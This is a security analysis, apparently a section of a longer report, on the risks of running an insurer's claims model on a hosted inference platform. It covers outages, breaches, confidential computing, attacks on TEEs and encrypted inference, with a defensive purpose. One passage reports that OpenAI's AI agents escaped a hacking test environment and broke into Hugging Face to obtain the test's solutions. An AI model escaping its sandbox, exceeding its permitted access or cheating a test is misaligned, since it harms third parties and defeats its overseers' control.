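An outage at Railway in May 2026, though not an attack, shows how much can depend on one account. According to Khanduri and De Arkland (2026), in *Incident Report*, an automated action by Google Cloud wrongly suspended Railway's account. Railway regained access ten minutes after finding the cause, but the outage lasted about eight hours because disks, computing and networking each had to be recovered separately. Customers' programs on Railway's own hardware and on AWS kept running, but nobody could reach them once Railway's stored routes expired, because the system that supplied new routes was on Google Cloud.

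Railway had more than three million users with around ten million services, according to TechRadar's *'We are livid and still trying to get all the details'* (2026). One customer quoted by InfoQ (2026) moved a business application to Microsoft's Azure in an emergency. The insurer would have had about 3,300 claims waiting after eight hours. A second host would have helped only if neither its logins nor its network addresses depended on the first host or a shared supplier.

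#### Moving the model

Suppose the insurer has prepared for this and its provider stops answering. The times below are assumed, except the download time, which follows from the file's size.

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Notice the loss and decide to move | 60 minutes |
| Start GPUs reserved with another company | 60 minutes |
| Download 140 gigabytes at 1 gigabit per second | 19 minutes |
| Check the hash and load the weights | 10 minutes |
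| Run 100 test claims at seven a minute | 14 minutes |
| Redirect requests | 10 minutes |

This adds up to just under three hours, by which time about 1,200 claims are waiting. The insurer can start moving before it knows whether the cause is an attack or a fault, so it can set a rule in advance, such as moving after an hour without answers.

Getting GPUs is the most uncertain part of the plan. The insurer needs at least eight 80-gigabyte GPUs to replace the four copies in the earlier example. If it hasn't reserved any, it will be looking for them at the same time as the provider's other customers, and could wait for days.

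The hash check shows that the backup is the file the insurer originally deployed, but only if the insurer computed the hash before uploading the model and recorded it where the provider can't change it. A backup downloaded from the platform later might already contain the attacker's changes. The insurer also needs its own copies of the instructions, settings and serving software. Running the test claims, whose correct decisions the insurer already knows, should reveal a mistake in any of these.

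Other staff can replace credentials while the model is loading. The old provider may hold keys to the insurer's storage or payment systems, and an attacker can keep using those keys after the insurer leaves. Deleting a key from the old platform isn't enough, as Fireworks warned its customers after its own breach. Infobae reports that Fireworks advised them to revoke the key with the company that issued it, create a new one and check the old one's activity. This is urgent because attackers tested stolen keys within 30 minutes in two cases that the security company Wiz traced.

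#### Clearing the queue

If B claims are waiting and the new service can handle C claims a day, the queue takes B / (C − 10,000) days to clear, because 10,000 new claims keep arriving every day. At exactly 10,000 a day it never clears. With a capacity of 12,000:

| Length of the outage | Claims waiting | Time to clear |
|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 1,250 | 15 hours |
| 8 hours | 3,300 | 40 hours |
| 3 days | 30,000 | 15 days |
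| 2 weeks | 140,000 | 70 days |

Temporarily renting more GPUs would greatly shorten these times, but the insurer should still release the queue gradually. When Railway recovered, it held back queued work to avoid overwhelming its systems, but GitHub, the code-hosting service it used for logins and builds, still began limiting its requests because so many arrived in bursts. The insurer also has to match claims by their identifying numbers so that it doesn't pay twice for a claim it sent just before the outage.

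#### Deciding claims without the model

During a long outage, the insurer must either let claims wait or decide them some other way. If an employee needs 15 minutes per claim, reviewing a full day's 10,000 claims by hand would take 2,500 hours, or about 313 employees working eight-hour days.

If the insurer approves everything instead, it pays 2,000 claims a day that the model would have refused, at a cost of $4 million. Approving everything also gives criminals a reason to cause the outage. If the insurer refuses everything, it turns away 8,000 people a day whose claims the model would have approved. It can reopen those claims later, whereas money already paid is hard to recover. But some people with valid claims will give up, and others may urgently need the money.

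The insurer does better to pay small claims automatically, have employees review the largest and let the rest wait. If half the claims are for less than $500 and average $250, it would pay 5,000 a day automatically, including about 1,000 that the model would have refused. Those 1,000 payments cost $250,000 a day. Twenty employees can review 640 claims a day, enough for the roughly 625 that exceed $10,000. The remaining 4,375 wait, so the queue holds about 61,000 claims after two weeks instead of 140,000. Limiting each policyholder to one automatic payment would make it harder for a fraud ring to split a large claim into many small ones.

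#### If the only copy was on the platform

None of this restores the model if the attacker deleted the only copy of the tuned weights. The insurer would have to download the public model it started from and train it again on past claims. If it still has the training examples and the exact settings, retraining mainly takes GPU time and testing. If those were stored only on the platform and the attacker deleted them too, employees would first have to select and label the claims again, which could take months.

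Because training involves randomness, the retrained model will have different weights and a different hash from the lost one. It will decide some claims differently, so the insurer has to test it as a new model. The insurer also can't rerun past claims on the lost model to find altered decisions.

A ransom demand is much more persuasive when the victim has no copy of the model outside the platform. An insurer with an outside copy doesn't need to buy its model back, although the attacker can still threaten to publish the weights, which nobody can take back once they are out. Paying may not work anyway. LowEndBox quotes the FBI's warning that a ransom doesn't guarantee the return of any data.

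Many insurers could easily avoid this problem. If they tuned a public model by training a small add-on file, they can save copies of both. Customers who tune a proprietary model through its developer's service often can't download the result. They can keep the training examples and have a different model ready, but they will need to tune and test that model too.

### Zeabur's closure

A breach can end a service even when the attacker deletes nothing. Zeabur, a small company that hosted applications, announced its closure after two intrusions in 2026. The first began on 27 August, when the attacker exploited a flaw in a program that a customer was running. *Zeabur August 2026 security incident* (Lin, 2026) describes how the attacker then obtained the company's administrative keys and, after that, the highest level of access to its AWS account.

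With that access, the attacker could presumably have deleted a lot, but instead read customers' stored passwords and keys. Zeabur's monitoring did not detect the intrusion. The company learned of it from a report of key abuse, 24 hours after the earliest suspicious request it later found in its logs.

Lin, the company's founder, wrote that Zeabur had since disabled or replaced every internal administrative key. In mid-October an attacker got in again using long-lived administrative credentials stored in readable form. Cybernews' *Vibe coding platform Zeabur collapses after back-to-back breaches expose 3.2M records* (2026) quotes Joseph Perry, an outside security researcher, as saying that some administrator credentials had apparently stayed active after August, including tokens issued in January 2024. Nobody had confirmed that the attacker obtained them in the August breach.

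Within a week of the October intrusion, Zeabur said it would begin closing services on 1 December and shut down the last servers by 31 December. Infobae, citing Wiz, calls the closure a consequence of the breach. But Lin says the platform had become increasingly complex and hard to maintain, and that the two incidents made its weaknesses clearer.

Unlike customers of Code Spaces and CloudNordic, Zeabur's customers had at least several weeks to copy their data. Rackspace gave less notice when it decided, within days of an intrusion on 17 November 2026, to close its Spot cloud service. According to TechRadar's *Rackspace forced to shut down Spot cloud platform following security breach* (2026), customers had until 8 December to move before Rackspace terminated whatever was still running.

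### Shutting down a compromised platform

A provider that discovers an intruder can stop further theft and tampering by taking the platform offline, but this also cuts off every customer. If it leaves the platform running while it investigates, customers keep getting answers they can't trust, and the attacker can keep copying data.

Providers resolve this conflict in different ways. In spring 2026, when attackers were exploiting a flaw in cPanel, a program for managing hosted websites, GoManilaHost shut down its cPanel servers. It explained that one compromised server could affect many customers' accounts, and that a shutdown would contain the threat and protect the integrity of their data. Another host, Skynethosting, also took its servers offline. Webhosting.today (2026) reports that some of Skynethosting's customers were still without service two weeks later, whereas other companies had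 installed the fix within two to three hours of the warning. That comparison favours quick repair, but fixing the flaw doesn't remove an intruder who is already inside.

A provider can also shut down only part of its service. Zeabur suspended AI Hub, its service for using AI models, as a precaution on 28 August, and AI Hub was still disabled when Lin published the full report. Railway suspended customers' deployments after an intruder broke in on 20 October 2026. According to UA.News' *Railway urges users to rotate secret keys after cyberattack*, which relays TechCrunch, this effectively froze customers' websites and applications. Financiarul's *Clienții Railway trebuie să revoce și să înlocuiască cheile de acces* (2026) describes the suspension more narrowly, as a block on publishing changes. If only publishing was blocked, customers' existing sites could stay online, but any changes the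 intruder had made could also stay in place.

A credible threat alone can cause a shutdown. In September 2026 federal authorities warned Kiteworks, which makes software for sharing sensitive files, of a planned attack. TechRadar's *Kiteworks tells users to shut down servers amid fears of 'imminent' cyberattack* reports that the company decided to take its hosted systems offline for nine hours, although it had no sign of a breach. A nine-hour shutdown would leave the insurer with 3,750 claims waiting.

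How the provider shuts down the service affects the investigation. Switching off a server erases its GPU memory, which may hold the only trace of weights that the attacker edited there. Disconnecting the server from the network also stops the service but preserves that memory for investigators, unless the attacker has left a program on the server that erases it.

The insurer can stop sending claims without waiting for the provider's decision. If it has an outside copy of the model and reserved GPUs, leaving takes about three hours and delays 1,200 claims. Without them, it might need two weeks to retrain the model. Even the mixed policy would then cost $3.5 million in small payments that the model would have refused, compared with the $2.8 million that the fraud ring from the earlier example would take over the same period. Staying with the compromised service may look cheaper than it is,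 because the $2.8 million covers only the fraud the insurer knows about, and the attacker could alter more decisions at any time.

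## What encryption and hardware isolation protect when the host is compromised

An insurer that can't quickly leave a compromised platform would lose much less if the platform's administrators had never been able to read its model or claims. Confidential inference is meant to keep both hidden from them by running the model inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), an area of a computer whose memory the processor shields from all other software, including the operating system and hypervisor. The host supplies the machines, storage and network, but handles the weights, claims and answers only in encrypted form.

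### How the weights reach the protected area

A hardware security module will decrypt the weights for anyone with administrative power over it. Confidential inference replaces that rule with a stricter one, under which a key service releases the key only to a particular program running in genuine protected hardware. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design guide by a security company and an AI developer, sets out the procedure. For the insurer it would work like this:

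1. Before uploading the model, the insurer encrypts the 140 gigabytes of weights and gives the key to a key service outside the platform. It also records the measurement of the program that may have the key. A measurement is a hash of the code.
2. The host starts the program in a TEE, and the hardware measures the software as it loads.
3. Inside the protected memory, the program creates a temporary pair of keys. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the private key can decrypt it.
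4. The hardware signs a report that contains the measurements and the public key. This signed report is the attestation.
5. The program sends the attestation to the key service through the host's network.
6. The key service checks the signature and compares the measurements with the approved ones. If they match, it encrypts the insurer's key with the temporary public key and sends it back.
7. The program decrypts the key, and then the weights, inside the protected area.

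The host relays every message in this exchange but cannot use any of them to obtain the decryption key. If an attacker puts their own public key into the attestation, the signature no longer matches. If they start a modified program that copies the weights out, its measurement is wrong and the key service refuses the request.

The insurer's servers need the key only when they load the model, which may happen once in several months. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that owners of especially risky models keep the key service offline the rest of the time. Somebody would then have to bring it back online before a replacement server could start, which would lengthen recovery from an outage.

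The GPU needs protection too, because it is a separate device from the processor. On chips that support confidential computing, such as NVIDIA's H100, the protected program encrypts the data again before sending it to the GPU, which decrypts it and disables its debugging tools. According to *CloakLM*, the GPU's memory still holds the weights unencrypted, and the hardware only controls which code may read them. The protection also doesn't cover the network between racks, so one unprotected machine in a large cluster can expose a model spread across the cluster. The insurer's model avoids this problem because it fits on two GPUs in one server.

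*CloakLM* cites earlier measurements of roughly 10 to 20% added delay. If capacity fell in proportion, a platform that could handle 12,000 claims a day would handle between 10,000 and 10,900. At 10,000, the insurer would have to rent more GPUs to clear a queue left by an outage.

### How a claim reaches the model

When an insurer sends claims to a hosted model over an ordinary encrypted connection, the encryption ends at the provider's gateway, where the host can read the claims. This is true even if the model's weights are protected. To keep the claims secret as well, the insurer's software has to encrypt each one so that only the program in the trusted execution environment (TEE) can decrypt it.

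The insurer's software asks for the attestation, checks it, and takes the public key from it. It then encrypts the claim with that key, and the program encrypts the answer in the same way before returning it. Several companies sell such services. Cohere's *Security Model* describes one in which the customer's software encrypts requests with keys generated inside the TEE, so that neither the load balancer nor Cohere's staff can read them.

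Encryption also protects the integrity of predictions, because an attacker at the gateway can't change "refuse" to "pay", or add a sentence to a claim, without corrupting the encrypted message. The insurer still has to verify that the right model is answering. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend a general-purpose program that can load any model, so its measurement alone doesn't identify the weights. The program should therefore check the weights against a hash the insurer recorded earlier.

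The host can still see when messages pass and how long they are, since ordinary encryption hides neither. "Refuse" is three letters longer than "pay", so an attacker could learn the insurer's decisions without decrypting anything. The insurer can prevent this by having the program pad every answer to the same length.

### Who is excluded and who must still be trusted

Pattern Labs and Anthropic assume the attacker controls every machine, network and storage area outside the TEE, which is close to full compromise as defined earlier. NVIDIA aims to protect the weights, their keys and the decrypted memory from anyone with privileged access to the host, hypervisor, storage or data centre, as long as they use the platform's normal controls.

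How well encryption protects the model depends largely on who runs the key service. The provider's own service is the most convenient, but an attacker who takes over the provider, or just the insurer's administrator account there, can change the rules to let themselves decrypt. Running the key service on the insurer's own machine removes that risk, but the insurer then has to secure it and write code that checks attestations correctly, which Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider a difficult engineering task. A third option is to generate the key inside the TEE and never let it leave. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that a report by the research organisation RAND in effect requires this for models that state-backed thieves are likely to want. This option is hard to build because some TEEs have no permanent storage for the key.

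The insurer must also trust the program. The key service releases the key to any program with an approved measurement, even if someone added malicious code before the insurer approved it. Publishing the source code helps only if the running program was built from that code. The most reliable check is a reproducible build, in which anyone can compile the published code and get an identical file. Without one, whoever compiles the program could add a way to read the claims or the weights.

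Customers cannot inspect some components. Cohere publishes its own code but lists several other components its customers must rely on, including the processor and GPU hardware, their firmware, and an Intel service that checks attestations. Attestation shows that the closed-source parts of the firmware are genuine and which version is running, but not that they are free of flaws.

Attestations also vary in how much of the software they cover. *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (Thijsman, Sebrechts and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four levels: the hardware, the firmware, the operating system's kernel, and all remaining software. The most basic attestations in use cover mainly the hardware and firmware, and only as they were at startup. Cloud providers often give tenants little information about the code that runs afterwards. An attestation that stops at the firmware would not show the insurer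 whether the serving software is the version it approved.

Availability still depends on the operator, in Cohere's service as in NVIDIA's.

### The NEAR AI breach of November 2026

NEAR AI, the AI arm of the blockchain project NEAR Protocol, sells private inference based on trusted execution environments (TEEs). In November 2026 an intruder got inside its protected environment. NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) says the intruder exploited a flaw in SGLang, an open-source serving program, to run their own code on one inference server. From there they reached other parts of the company's infrastructure.

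On 8 November, the intruder could have watched users' requests as that server processed them, including requests in confidential mode. NEAR AI does not say that the intruder did this, or how many requests passed through the server.

The confirmed losses came from systems outside the protected environment. The intruder downloaded names, email addresses and some billing details for about 100 users from a system behind a discontinued chat product. They also took chat history, settings and logs from 18 AI agents on an old deployment that did not use TEEs. Logs exposed two customers' access keys. The company found no sign that the intruder had reached the conversations stored in the discontinued chat product or any uploaded files.

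The company acknowledged, in a statement quoted by The Block, that confidential computing protects data from the operator and the host, but not from a flaw in the software inside the environment. NVIDIA's threat model contains the same exception. Attestation couldn't have prevented the attack, because the flawed version of SGLang was presumably the one customers had been told to expect. The hardware would have measured it correctly at startup, and the intruder's code came in later, through the program's handling of data.

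The same kind of flaw would be worse for the insurer, because the machine that reads its claims holds the decrypted weights in memory. Serving programs are large and depend on many other packages, so Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise keeping only what the model needs in the protected area.

NEAR AI paused its cloud service during the investigation, repaired the flaw on all its inference servers, and replaced the affected credentials. It also promised to examine its inference software as rigorously as the protected environment. Such a repair is incomplete until the key service stops accepting the old version. Otherwise, an attacker who controls the host can start the old version again, wait for it to receive the key, and exploit the known flaw. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this attack "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave".

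In a separate incident that month, the security researcher HD Moore planted fake secrets in prompts to AI providers and watched for anyone who tried to use them. Miller (2026) reports in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* that the marketplace OpenRouter then disconnected three providers, apparently including Phala, which runs only TEE-based inference. Miller notes that the sample is small. The disconnection alone also doesn't establish that a secret escaped from protected memory, because a prompt can leak earlier, at a gateway that decrypts it.

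### Physical attacks on protected memory

Someone who can open the server can attack the protected memory itself. In autumn 2025, researchers published three such attacks, called Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. All three use an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between the processor and its memory chips.

A team led by KU Leuven built the Battering RAM board for about $50. An attacker installs it once, and it behaves normally while the machine starts and checks its memory, then redirects some memory addresses to places the attacker controls. The board let the researchers read and change data protected by Intel's older SGX. On AMD's equivalent, they could tamper with a protected virtual machine and still obtain a valid attestation.

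WireTap and TEE.fail, both from groups at Georgia Tech and Purdue, record the encrypted traffic between processor and memory with equipment that costs under $1,000. The processors they attacked always encrypt the same value at the same address in the same way, so repeated patterns reveal what the processor is calculating. WireTap recovered an attestation signing key from an Intel server with older memory. TEE.fail extended the method to newer DDR5 memory and current Intel and AMD protections. Because attestation for NVIDIA's GPUs relies on the processor beside them, TEE.fail undermined that as well.

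Losing a signing key is particularly serious because the thief can sign false attestations. These would carry a valid signature and the approved measurement, so the insurer's key service would send the decryption key to a program on an unprotected machine. The thief could then decrypt all 140 gigabytes after opening one other server, without touching the one that runs the insurer's model.

Intel and AMD replied that their products are not designed to resist physical attacks of this kind. NVIDIA also excludes them, and Cohere lists attacks that need deep physical access as a remaining risk. This limit is reasonable against a remote intruder but much less reassuring if the provider is dishonest, because its staff can open the server whenever they like.

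Specialists seem to regard the problem as unsolved. For *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society identified and ranked the most important work in AI security. Confidential computing came fourth, and a tamper-proof hardware module for storing weights came eighth. Some of the researchers who wrote the paper work for Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, which sells related security services and discloses this interest.

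### Designs that shield only part of a model

Some systems use a TEE on the processor but leave the heavy calculation to an ordinary GPU. This is cheaper and works on older hardware, and researchers have proposed it mainly for models that run on customers' own machines. Saini, Jiang and Liu broke the secrecy of one such design and the tamper checks of two others in *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026).

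The designs hide data from the GPU by adding random noise. Suppose the TEE needs to multiply a list of numbers a by a table of weights W. It sends a + m to the GPU, where m is noise, and gets back

(a + m)W = aW + mW

It then subtracts mW to obtain the correct result. But calculating mW for fresh noise takes as much work as the original multiplication, so the GPU would save nothing. To get round this, the designs prepare K noise lists and their results once, then mix them in new proportions for every request:

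m = α₁m₁ + α₂m₂ + … + α_K m_K

The TEE can calculate mW with little computation by mixing the stored results in the same proportions. However, the noise is now much less random than it looks, because every m, though it contains many numbers, is a mixture of the same K lists. An attacker who watches enough requests can work out which mixtures are possible and use algebra to separate the noise from the data.

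Saini and colleagues attacked the secrecy of model weights in a design where the GPU holds the weights in a shuffled order and the TEE keeps the order secret. They recovered the secrets of one layer of LLaMA-3 8B in about six minutes. At that rate, all 32 layers would take a little over three hours. They also report that the attack scales to models with 405 billion parameters.

The two integrity designs, Soter and TSQP, mix hidden test inputs with the real data and check whether the GPU returns correct results for them. Both build all their test inputs from a small fixed set, which has ten members in Soter. Once attackers can recognise the test inputs, they can return correct results for those and alter the results for everything else.

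Saini and colleagues assumed a perfect TEE, so better hardware wouldn't fix these designs. Fresh noise for each request would, but it would also slow them down, which the designers were trying to avoid. A provider's claim to use a TEE is therefore little assurance unless the GPU is protected as well.

### Computing on encrypted claims

With fully homomorphic encryption, a customer doesn't have to trust the host's hardware with its data. An insurer, for example, encrypts a claim with a key that never leaves its own machines. The host computes on the encrypted claim and produces an encrypted answer that only the insurer can read.

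The encryption scheme that large models use can only add, multiply and rotate lists of encrypted numbers. The host has to approximate every other operation with long sums and products. It can also do only a limited number of successive multiplications before it must refresh the encrypted numbers, which takes a lot of computation.

*Cerium* (Jayashankar, Kim and colleagues, 2026) made this much faster on ordinary data centre GPUs. Using eight of NVIDIA's B200 GPUs, it took 43 seconds to process a 128-token prompt with Llama3-8B and produce the first token of the answer, a calculation that included 5,890 refreshes. On four older A100 GPUs it took 155 seconds, whereas an earlier estimate for the same task and hardware, adjusted to the same prompt length, was more than three and a half hours. *Cerium* also reduced the storage needed for the encoded weights from 112 terabytes to just under one.

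Without encryption, a single B200 does the same work in 0.02 seconds, so the encrypted version takes over 2,000 times as long on eight times as many GPUs. A one-word decision needs only the first token, so the insurer could process its 10,000 daily claims on five such machines, or 40 GPUs. But that assumes claims of about 100 words and a model with less than an eighth as many parameters as the insurer's. Jayashankar and colleagues recommend the method for work that can wait, such as reviewing legal documents or medical risk scores, and leave generating longer answers efficiently to future research.

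Encrypting the inputs protects only the claims. The server in this design holds the weights in readable form, so an attacker who controls it can still copy the model. The encryption also doesn't guarantee a correct result. Jayashankar and colleagues assume a host that follows the procedure, and they exclude one that deliberately returns wrong answers. Such a host could send back an encrypted "pay" without reading the claim. It couldn't recognise the fraud ring's claims by their content, but the ring could tell its accomplice when it would submit them.

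### Hiding the weights in GPU memory

*CloakLM*, by contrast, protects the weights but not the claims. It leaves the weights unencrypted but scatters them so that an attacker who copies the raw memory can't reassemble the model.

Serving software normally stores each table of weights in one continuous block of memory, with the layers more or less in order, so a stolen copy of the memory is fairly easy to interpret. *CloakLM* loads the layers in random order and scatters each table across separate pages of memory. It also fills the link between the processor and the GPU with meaningless traffic, which slows anyone copying data across it.

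With an ordinary layout, the researchers rebuilt up to 11 gigabytes of model data from a memory dump in about eight hours, but with the scattered layout they couldn't rebuild even 64 megabytes in the same time. They also simulated an eavesdropper on the link to the GPU, using a small image classifier instead of a language model. The eavesdropper's copy of the classifier was about 90% accurate without the defence and about 50% accurate with it, which is no better than guessing between two categories.

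The defence didn't measurably slow the models' answers. It added about 1.1 seconds of loading time per gigabyte, so the insurer's model would take roughly two and a half minutes longer to start.

This gives good protection for its overhead against a neighbouring tenant or a device attached to the link. It doesn't help against full compromise, and *CloakLM* explicitly excludes an attacker who controls the host's operating system or hypervisor. The serving software has to track where each page is, so such an attacker can read its list of page locations and reassemble the weights. The method could still complement a TEE, because the weights remain unencrypted in the GPU's memory, where a physical attacker might reach them.

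### Safeguards compared

The table applies to an attacker who controls all the host's software but doesn't open the servers. It also includes two safeguards from earlier sections: proofs of inference and a copy of the model kept outside the platform.

| Safeguard | Weight secrecy | Request secrecy | Prediction integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption on disk | Fails once the server loads the model | None | None | None |
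| TEE that includes the GPU, with an outside key service and requests encrypted to the TEE | Holds unless the software inside has a flaw | Holds with the same exception; timing and length stay visible | Holds with the same exception, if the program also checks the weights | None |
| Partial shielding with reused noise | Broken in the design tested | Not its purpose | Broken in Soter and TSQP | None |
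| Computing on encrypted claims | None | Holds | None | None |
| *CloakLM* | Fails against this attacker | None | None | None |
| Proof of each answer | None | None | Holds, but too slow for every claim | None |
| Outside copy of the model | None | None | Allows rechecking after the answer | Restores service after a move |

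## Why full compromise is considered unlikely with trusted providers

The insurer could reasonably skip most of these safeguards if attackers almost never take over a well-run platform. Customers of a trusted provider depend on this, because they can't fully check the provider's honesty or security for themselves. The argument has four premises:

1. Large providers spend more on security than their customers could.
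2. An attacker has to defeat several separate layers of protection to gain full control.
3. Providers lose business if they fail, so they have good reason to be honest and careful.
4. Few full compromises are known.

All four reasons are at least partly true, and they make it plausible that full compromise of a large provider is rare. But they don't show how rare it is, and an attacker can do much of the same damage with less than full control.

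### An assumption more than a finding

Much research on AI security assumes that the provider is honest without defending that assumption. According to Zhou and colleagues, most model-focused research avoids the question by trusting the provider. *PublicCheck* makes a similar point about earlier methods for watermarking and fingerprinting models. The survey *Confidential Machine Learning on Untrusted Platforms* (2020) finds that most methods for private machine learning assume an honest-but-curious cloud.

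When researchers assume that the provider is trustworthy, they usually do so to limit what they have to study. Somebody investigating malicious users has good reason to leave the provider out, but that choice isn't an estimate of how often providers fail. Other researchers don't assume that the provider can be trusted. *Fortify Your Foundations* (2024), which deals with large models on rented clouds, has the model's owner trust only the hardware, not the cloud company or its administrators. *Atlas* (2025), a system for recording how a model was made, treats corrupt insiders and outside intruders at model-hosting companies as threats.

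Customers may also trust a provider because they have little choice. Zhou and colleagues reviewed 50 defences and found that customers couldn't adopt any of the cryptographic or hardware protections against the provider without its cooperation.

### Layers that share a weakness

Suppose a platform has four layers of protection, and attackers have a 10% chance of defeating each one in a given year. If the layers fail independently, the chance that all four fail is

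0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001, or 0.01% a year

Now suppose that one administrator credential opens all four layers, and that somebody steals it with 1% probability a year. The chance of full compromise becomes

1 − (1 − 0.01)(1 − 0.0001) ≈ 0.0101, or about 1% a year

The credential makes full compromise about a hundred times as likely, and strengthening the layers then barely reduces the risk. Halving the chance that an attacker defeats each layer leaves the total risk at about 1%, while halving the chance that the provider loses the credential lowers it to about 0.5%.

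Layers can also fail together without a master credential, because the machines in one layer often hold keys to the next. If an attacker has a 10% chance of breaching the outermost layer and then a 50% chance of breaching each of the other three, the chance of breaching all four is 0.1 × 0.5³, or 1.25%.

*Agentic Attacks in the Wild* (McCarthy and Ramati, 2026) describes a real intrusion of this kind. McCarthy and Ramati, who work at the Google-owned cloud security company Wiz, tracked an attacker who used automated AI agents against more than a dozen organisations in October and November 2026. In one successful attack, the attacker used a single application's stolen token to gain control of a server, found more credentials there, and used one of them to gain administrator rights over the whole cluster.

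A supplier can expose many customers at once. Companies that used Qubole, a data-processing service, had given its AWS account permission to enter their own accounts. *Trusted by Default* (Morrow, Johnstone and Read, 2026) reports that between 14 and 26 October 2026, an attacker used credentials from an account associated with Qubole to enter several customers' cloud environments, collect secrets and read stored files. Because the customers had already granted this access, the attacker didn't need to defeat AWS's own protections.

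Shared software creates a similar weakness, because several layers can all fail on the same day if they install the same tampered package. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cloud Vulnerabilities Surge Fourfold in Less Than a Year* (2026) reports figures from Datadog, which sells cloud monitoring. The average application in Datadog's data depends on 149 outside software packages, and 60% of the organisations run package versions released less than 24 hours earlier.

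### The largest clouds

#### Microsoft's signing key in 2023

A signing key lets a login system mark its tokens as genuine, so whoever holds the key can issue tokens for other people's accounts. In May and June 2023, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government used a stolen Microsoft key to read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people. The group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the US State Department alone. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, investigated the theft in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024).

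Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and planned to retire it in March 2021, but the retirement was delayed. The key should have worked only for consumer email, but a separate flaw in the login system meant that Microsoft's business email accepted it too. With the key and the flaw, the group could access essentially any Exchange Online account in the world. When the board published its report, Microsoft still didn't know how or when the group had obtained the key.

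The State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the intrusion on 15 June 2023. The department had written its own alert rule, which relied on a log that Microsoft provided only with a premium licence. In all, the group had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks.

This was a partial compromise by the definition used here. The group could enter mailboxes across many organisations, but it didn't stop the logging that led to its discovery, so it had less control than a full compromise would give. The case is still strong evidence against the idea of separate layers, because one old key and one flaw gave access to accounts worldwide.

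#### The Entra ID flaw in 2025

In July 2025 Dirk-jan Mollema, a security researcher, found a flaw in Entra ID, the system that manages logins for Microsoft's business customers. Mollema's *One Token to rule them all* explains that an attacker could have made any change in a customer's account that the customer's top administrator could make. From there, the attacker could have reached the customer's Microsoft 365 and Azure services. The flaw's entry in MITRE's public catalogue of software flaws, *CVE-2025-55241* (2025), gives it the maximum severity of 10 and rates its effects on confidentiality, integrity and availability as high.

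If the insurer's model had been on Azure, an attacker could probably have copied, replaced or deleted it. The same flaw affected nearly every other customer, so an attacker could have done almost as much damage as one who controlled the control plane.

ITPro's *A terrifying Microsoft flaw* reports that nobody appears to have exploited the flaw. That is weak reassurance if SecurityWeek is right that Mollema could have entered almost any customer's account without leaving a trace.

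### Younger AI companies

#### Hugging Face in July 2026

In July 2026, a group of AI agents broke into Hugging Face and moved through its internal clusters. OpenAI (2026) identified them as its own models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one. OpenAI was testing them on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises, with their usual refusals reduced. The models escaped the test environment, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the solutions, and broke in to get them. OpenAI calls the result a "platform-level compromise".

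SC Media's *AI agents breach production systems, spread malware in major exploits* describes more damage than Hugging Face reported on 16 July, when it was still assessing the intrusion. According to the later article, the agents ran code on 41 machines that processed datasets, and reached private repositories, credentials and connected infrastructure. Hugging Face's finding of no tampering with public models comes from its early disclosure on 16 July.

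This compromise was also partial, though serious. Hugging Face's monitoring caught the agents, and enough records remained for its staff to reconstruct what the agents did.

#### Wiz's count of affected platforms

*“Black October” for AI Developer Platforms* (Read and McCarthy, 2026) listed nine platforms for AI developers that had disclosed security incidents in October 2026. Infobae reported at least 14 by 5 November. On 23 November, McCarthy and Ramati reported twenty related incidents since the original list. That would bring the total to 29, although they don't describe all the newer victims as AI platforms.

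Fireworks AI, Zeabur and Lightning AI blamed the attacks on stolen or misused credentials. Railway blamed a weakness in the system that builds customers' programs, Warp blamed an outside supplier, and OpenCode blamed an old system. According to the public reports, the attackers were mostly looking for passwords and keys that customers had stored on the platforms. Wiz found no flaw common to all the cases and too little evidence to blame a single group.

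Most of these incidents appear to have been partial compromises, but many of the companies have published few details. Zeabur came closest to full compromise, because the attacker obtained the highest level of access to its AWS account. A large owner doesn't guarantee protection. Brev belongs to Nvidia and had an intruder from 4 to 20 October.

| Case | What the attacker reached | Full or partial | Who noticed |
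|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft signing key, 2023 | Email at 22 organisations; the key could open almost any account | Partial | A customer |
| Entra ID flaw, 2025 | Nothing known; potentially nearly every customer's account | No known attack; potentially close to full | An outside researcher |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | 41 machines, several clusters, private repositories and credentials | Partial | The provider |
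| Wiz's count, October and November 2026 | Mostly customers' stored keys and settings | Mostly partial; Zeabur close to full | Varied |

The evidence is much worse for the younger companies than for the largest clouds. The Microsoft theft involved a state-backed group and an unexplained loss of a key, whereas several younger companies lost data through ordinary stolen credentials. But a customer often depends on both kinds of company, because many young companies rent their servers. Fireworks AI, for example, lost data in late October through a cloud company that hosted its development machines. If a large cloud has a 0.5% chance of failing in a year and the inference company running on it has a 5% chance, the combined risk is about 5.5%.

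### Whether providers spend enough

Large providers can afford far more security staff than an insurer, but the 2023 theft is good evidence that they don't always use that advantage well. The Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's corporate culture gave too little priority to security investment and risk management. Other cloud companies had controls that Microsoft lacked, so those controls were available and affordable.

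Practical 365's *Death by Token* points out that the Entra ID flaw went unnoticed throughout the large security programme Microsoft began after the theft, until Mollema found it. Security spending also can't prevent every ordinary error. ITPro's *Wiz: 80% of cloud breaches are caused by basic mistakes* (2026) reports that most of the cloud breaches Wiz analysed from 2025 came from familiar problems such as exposed passwords and wrong settings. These figures include mistakes by customers as well as providers.

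Providers also need more security than their customers because they attract stronger attackers. A thief who takes over a platform with 10,000 customers may get thousands of models, rather than the one claims model on the insurer's own server, so the attack is worth far more time and money. If the provider spends 100 times as much on security as the insurer but is worth 1,000 times as much to an attacker, it could still be less well protected relative to its value.

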